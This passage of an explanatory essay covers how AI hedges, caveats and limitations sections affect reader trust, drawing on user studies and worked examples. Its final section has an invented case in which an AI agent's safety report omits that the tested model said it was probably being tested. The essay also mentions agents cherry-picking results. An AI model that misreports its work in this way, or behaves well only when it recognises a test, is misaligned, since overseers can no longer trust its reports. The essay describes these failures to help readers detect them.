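| Hedged | 120 | 320 | 27% |
| Unhedged | 80 | 480 | 14% |
| All claims | 200 | 800 | 20% |

A reader who estimates a 20% chance of error should raise that to 27% after seeing a hedge and lower it to 14% if there is none.

If the model instead hedges half of the wrong claims and half of the right ones, 100 of the 500 hedged claims are wrong, and so are 100 of the 500 unhedged ones. The chance of error is 20% either way, so the hedges don't help a reader tell which claims are wrong, even if they make the text sound careful.

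The general rule is easiest to write in odds, the number of wrong claims divided by the number of right ones:

> odds of error after a hedge = odds of error before × (share of wrong claims hedged / share of right claims hedged)

In the first example, the odds of error start at 200/800, or 0.25. For a hedged claim, multiplying by 0.6/0.4 gives 0.375, which is a 27% chance of error. For an unhedged claim, the multiplier is 0.4/0.6, the share of wrong claims left unhedged divided by the share of correct claims left unhedged.

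These invented rates are close to some real ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had three OpenAI models pick out puzzle pieces based on a person's description and state how likely each piece was to be the right one. If the models had hedged whenever the spread of those probabilities was above its median, they would have hedged 57% to 68% of their wrong choices and 41% to 48% of their right ones.

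A hedge can pass this test without adding to what the reader knows. In another invented case, a model answers equal numbers of hard and easy questions, and gets 40% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones wrong. It hedges 60% of its hard answers and 20% of its easy ones, whether or not they are right. Overall, 31% of hedged answers and 17% of unhedged ones are wrong. But 40% of the hard answers are wrong with or without a hedge, so a reader who can already tell that a question is hard learns nothing from the hedge.

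### Why the lack of a hedge means so little

Models rarely hedge short answers unless asked to, and many reward models discourage hedging. If 20% of a model's claims are wrong, and it hedges 5% of its wrong claims and 1% of its right ones, then 56% of its hedged claims are wrong, so a hedge is a strong warning. The lack of a hedge barely changes the reader's estimate, because 19% of the unhedged claims are also wrong.

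Explicit statements of certainty aren't much safer to rely on. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues gave models from 2023 four-option exam questions, mostly with prompts that asked them to express certainty or doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time. The wording carried some information, but a reader who trusted every answer that expressed certainty would have been wrong almost half the time.

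People nevertheless treat plain wording as confident. The same researchers showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it expressed certainty. When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

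Further experiments gave participants feedback over 50 rounds. When the AI expressed certainty only on right answers and doubt only on wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, the AI expressed certainty in five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants averaged 76% in the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% in the later ones, even though the AI's wording was accurate by then. When the AI instead expressed doubt about five right answers, participants recovered to 98%. Each version had only 25 participants, but the results suggest that misplaced confidence can do more lasting damage than misplaced doubt.

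### How people respond to hedges

Even hedges placed at random can help people who are able to check the answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered yes-or-no medical questions, and most of the participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half of the questions. For two groups, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the AI's answers, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

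First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered participants' agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker, statistically insignificant effects. Participants without the AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%.

The first-person hedges probably helped by prompting people to check. Participants in that group reported using their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Because the AI was wrong half the time, extra checking was likely to catch errors. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same hedges would have added work and corrected few errors.

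Most participants who saw hedges (102 of 186) took them as a sign that the AI couldn't answer that particular question, even though the researchers had assigned the hedges at random. A few suggested other motives, such as avoiding liability or seeming thoughtful.

Where an AI hedges matters much more when people can't check its answers. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 participants recorded exchanges in which an AI chose puzzle pieces, and asked whether they would accept each choice. The AI's choices were right 36% of the time. The table leaves out a group that could see the AI's board.

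| What participants read | Accepted wrong choices | Accepted right choices |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| Message with a precise description of the chosen piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong choices | 36% | 74% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |

In the third row, the researchers used the correct answers to place the hedges, which no deployed model could do. In the last row, the hedges depended on the model's stated probabilities, which separated right from wrong no better than chance on these choices. This is close to the case where right and wrong choices are hedged equally often, yet participants still followed the hedges. Compared with the description alone, acceptance fell by 7 percentage points for wrong choices and by more than 18 for right ones.

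Even in the third row, where every hedged choice was wrong, roughly 47% of the unhedged choices were wrong too. The precise description helped without any hedge, because participants could compare it with what they had asked for. Readers can check a specific scope limit against their own request in the same way.

Tone also affects how closely people read. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants each read an AI's reasoning about a moral situation, in hedged, neutral or confident wording. Many of the explanations contained a planted error. Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, but their trust in the AI hardly changed.

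Those percentages appear to include explanations with no planted error, since participants detected the planted errors about 58% of the time on average. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report an error, whether or not one was there.

Other warnings can lower trust without making people more careful. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search results to 4,927 Americans. Some of them saw statements highlighted in green if Google had found similar content and in orange if it had not. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on a 7-point scale, and participants spent about five seconds less on each result. Trust was 0.338 points lower for results with only orange highlighting than for those with both colours, so most of the lost trust probably came from the orange-only version. No version had only green, so we can't tell from this experiment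 how people respond to expressed confidence alone.

More detailed disclaimers don't clearly help readers decide how much to trust a model. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared a generic disclaimer with cards that described the risks of language models. Among 500 participants, the cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards about health risks lowered it further. But overall, participants did not become more confident about when to rely on AI. People who knew more about AI did gain confidence from the cards, while those who disliked analytical thinking lost some. The study did not measure whether participants made good decisions about when to rely on AI.

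### Long limitations sections that miss the point

A limitations section can mislead readers in a way that a single hedge cannot, because a long and sensible list suggests that any other problems are minor. The report on technology adoption that listed five limitations would have given that impression, although it left out the ones that mattered. If it had listed none, readers might have looked for problems themselves.

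The rule about hedging rates also applies to limitations sections. If agents write plausible ones for sound and unsound reports alike, the presence of one should not change a reader's trust. Length is a poor guide too, because an agent can add "small sample" or "English only" to almost any study.

A missing limitation is also hard to notice, because nothing in the text shows that it is absent. In Park and colleagues' study, participants detected 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of missing steps in the reasoning.

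A caveat may even increase a reader's trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, one respondent said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. This is weak evidence, since respondents rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for texts with a bold one.

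### Checks a reader can make

The most direct check is to have the model repeat the analysis in a new conversation, without showing it the first report, and compare the conclusions. Differences can reveal doubt that isn't apparent from the wording. Tao and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on GPT-5 mini's answers about lesser-known people and works. A measure based on repeated sampling separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.57 for the model's wording under an ordinary prompt. On a harder set of questions, the wording did slightly better than sampling, at 0.76 compared with 0.73, perhaps because the researchers counted refusals as zero confidence.

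Repeating a short answer takes minutes, but repeating a research project can cost as much as the original, up to $3,000 per paper in Kirgis and colleagues' study. A few repeats may also agree by luck. If a model reaches a conclusion 70% of the time, five runs will all reach it about 17% of the time. More runs won't expose an error that the model always makes or a flaw in data that every run uses. A model from another developer may avoid the error, but it will still be using the flawed data.

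A quicker check is to ask which result each caveat would change. In the magnesium answer, limiting the scope to older adults with insomnia changes who can expect a benefit, while the advice to consult a professional changes no claim about magnesium. The reader can then ask what would overturn the main result and see whether the caveats mention it. In the technology report, a different set of weights would have overturned the main result.

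This takes only minutes for someone who knows the subject, but it may miss problems that the reader doesn't think of. Another model can suggest some of those, but it may also raise false alarms. When Park and colleagues asked models specifically about missing steps, the models detected 90% of the omissions but also flagged half of the sound explanations. With a more general list of error types, the models detected 79% of the omissions and flagged 20% of the sound explanations.

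Tracing scope limits to the sources takes longer. The reader opens the document cited for a main conclusion and checks whether its population, conditions, comparison and duration match those in the report. The abstract alone may not be enough for this. Some reports cite dozens of documents, so it makes sense to start with the conclusions that affect a decision.

Readers often don't open the sources a report cites. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants said they had used the linked sources for about two-thirds of the answers but clicked on links for only about a third. Li and Aral found that references raised trust by 0.091 points, and that replacing valid links with broken or irrelevant ones made no significant difference to trust. Even a reader who opens every source will miss evidence the report didn't cite and limits the sources leave out.

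For work done by an agent, the reader can compare the stated limits with the logs, code and data. The reader can check whether the number of runs matches, whether every planned experiment took place, and whether the agent chose the best of several results. Of the checks discussed here, only this comparison can show that an agent left out a problem it had written down. It requires access to the files and often hours of expert time, though an AI judge can do part of the work. But a complete and accurate log may still record a badly designed experiment, and it contains no mention of a flaw the agent never noticed.

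### When the reader cannot redo the work

Readers of model-written safety research may be unable to do several of these checks. The model under study may be unreleased, the experiments may need more computing power than an outsider has, and the developer may withhold the logs because they contain dangerous information.

In an invented example, an AI agent tests whether an unreleased model will disable the software that monitors it. The model never does so in 300 simulated tasks, and the agent reports that such sabotage is "unlikely". The agent lists three limitations: the tasks were in English, they covered only office work, and they used one version of the model. It doesn't mention that in 120 of the tasks the model wrote that it was probably being tested.

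With no sabotage in 300 independent runs, the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate is about 3/300, or 1%. Leaving out the 120 runs raises it to 3/180, or 1.7%. That change is small, but the missing limitation could matter much more, because neither bound applies to real use if the model behaves well because it recognises tests. A reader could not learn of this possibility from the three stated limitations.

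An outside reader could not rerun the tests, but could still ask what would overturn the conclusion. One obvious possibility is that the model knew it was being tested, so the reader could ask the developer whether anyone had checked for this. Excerpts chosen by the developer would not settle the question, because they can't show how often it happened.

An independent reviewer with access could read a random sample of, say, 20 of the 300 transcripts. If 120 of the 300 mentioned testing, the chance that the sample would include none of them is less than 1 in 10,000. If only 15 did, the chance would be about 35%. The reviewer would also miss any run in which the model recognised the test without mentioning it.

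Having another model review the report costs less, but its agreement is weaker evidence if it is closely related to the model that wrote the report, because the two may make the same mistakes. The reviewing model also can't find a problem in the transcripts if it sees only the finished text.

A reader who can't arrange any of these checks should start from how often similar reports were wrong. Caveats should change that estimate only as much as the known error rates of hedged and unhedged claims justify, and rates from trivia questions or puzzles may not apply to safety research. Developers could measure the relevant rates by having independent experts check a random sample of model-written safety reports and publishing how many hedged and unhedged conclusions were wrong.
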